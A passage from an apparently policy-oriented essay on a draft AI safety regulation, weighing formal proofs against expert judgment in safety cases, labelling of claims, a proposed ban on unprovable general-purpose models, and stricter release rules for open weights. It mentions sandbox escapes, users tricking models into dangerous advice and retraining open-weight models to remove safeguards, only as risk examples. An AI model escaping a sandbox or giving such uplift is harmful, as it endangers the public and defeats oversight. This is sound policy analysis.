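The draft addresses this by starting with a list of harms instead of a list of theorems. The developer would have to put all 40 tools under "data leaves the company" and admit that 28 have no proof. This works only if the list is complete, and neither a proof nor a regulator can guarantee that. Incident reports would help by revealing harms missing from the list.

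Proofs can also draw attention away from larger risks. Suppose experts estimate that the yearly risk of serious harm is 1 percent from sandbox escapes and 4 percent from users who trick the model into giving dangerous advice. A perfect proof about the sandbox would still leave four-fifths of the combined risk. Engineers may still prefer to work on the sandbox because the proof gives them a clear goal, and managers may like reporting a finished theorem. The ranking in the first clause is meant to counter this. A regulator could also ask how many staff hours went to each item, but companies could easily adjust those figures.

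A third danger is that a proof of one part makes the whole argument look stronger than it is. Suppose a safety case needs three claims to be true. The first has a proof and is almost certainly true. The second has an attestation and a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and experts give the third a 20 percent chance. The chance that at least one claim is wrong could be as high as 20.1 percent. Replacing the attestation with a perfect proof would lower this only to 20 percent.

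The labels in the draft help if developers apply them to conclusions as well as to single claims. A conclusion that depends on expert judgment should be labeled "judged", however many theorems support it. The regulator should apply the same rule to advertising, since many customers will never see the safety case. VIPER's buyers might have been less disappointed if the word "proven" had applied only to the part a machine had checked.

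Readers may still take the label "recorded" to mean that the result was good, so the label for a safety filter should also give the filter's measured error rate.

### Requiring proof that a model cannot help

The draft doesn't require developers to prove that their models can't help anyone build a weapon. A law that did would in effect ban general-purpose models, because nobody can prove this about them. It could still allow narrower systems, such as a chess program whose developer proves that it only outputs legal chess moves, since few people would worry that such a program could help build a weapon.

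Supporters have a serious case for accepting the ban. The people who would die in an attack never agreed to the risk, while the developer earns the profits. If a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, that is 100 expected deaths a year, even though the developer may sincerely describe the model's uplift as limited. Supporters can also argue that a ban would push companies toward systems with narrow, provable abilities, which might provide much of the benefit. If companies later found a way to prove more, the ban would automatically cover fewer systems.

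The comparison with medicine supports requiring affirmative evidence of safety more than it supports requiring proof. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, but regulators accept clinical trials as evidence. Hardly any drug would reach the market if regulators demanded a mathematical proof.

The best argument against the ban is that it would treat all general-purpose models alike. A small model that knows little biology would fail the test along with the most capable one. A developer that filtered dangerous material out of its training data would gain nothing, because its model would still lack a proof. So the law would remove one of the main reasons to make these models safer. It would also stop people from using them for medicine and for proving that software is secure, and those proofs protect against some attacks by AI. People could still get models from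 countries without such a law, including models with fewer safeguards.

Supporters of a ban could answer the last point by seeking an international agreement, but they have no good answer to the first. A rule based on reviewed evidence lets the regulator distinguish weak models from strong ones, even if imperfectly, and reward precautions that work. The regulator should assume that a frontier model can give dangerous help until the evidence suggests otherwise, and require the developer to show how well its safeguards and access checks prevent that help.

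Models with public weights need a stricter rule, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The developer shouldn't publish the weights unless reviewed tests, including attempts to retrain the model on dangerous material, show that the uplift is below the regulator's limit. This would ban publishing the weights of some models, which would be a loss for researchers who depend on public weights. They could still apply to study such a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can correct a mistake after release.
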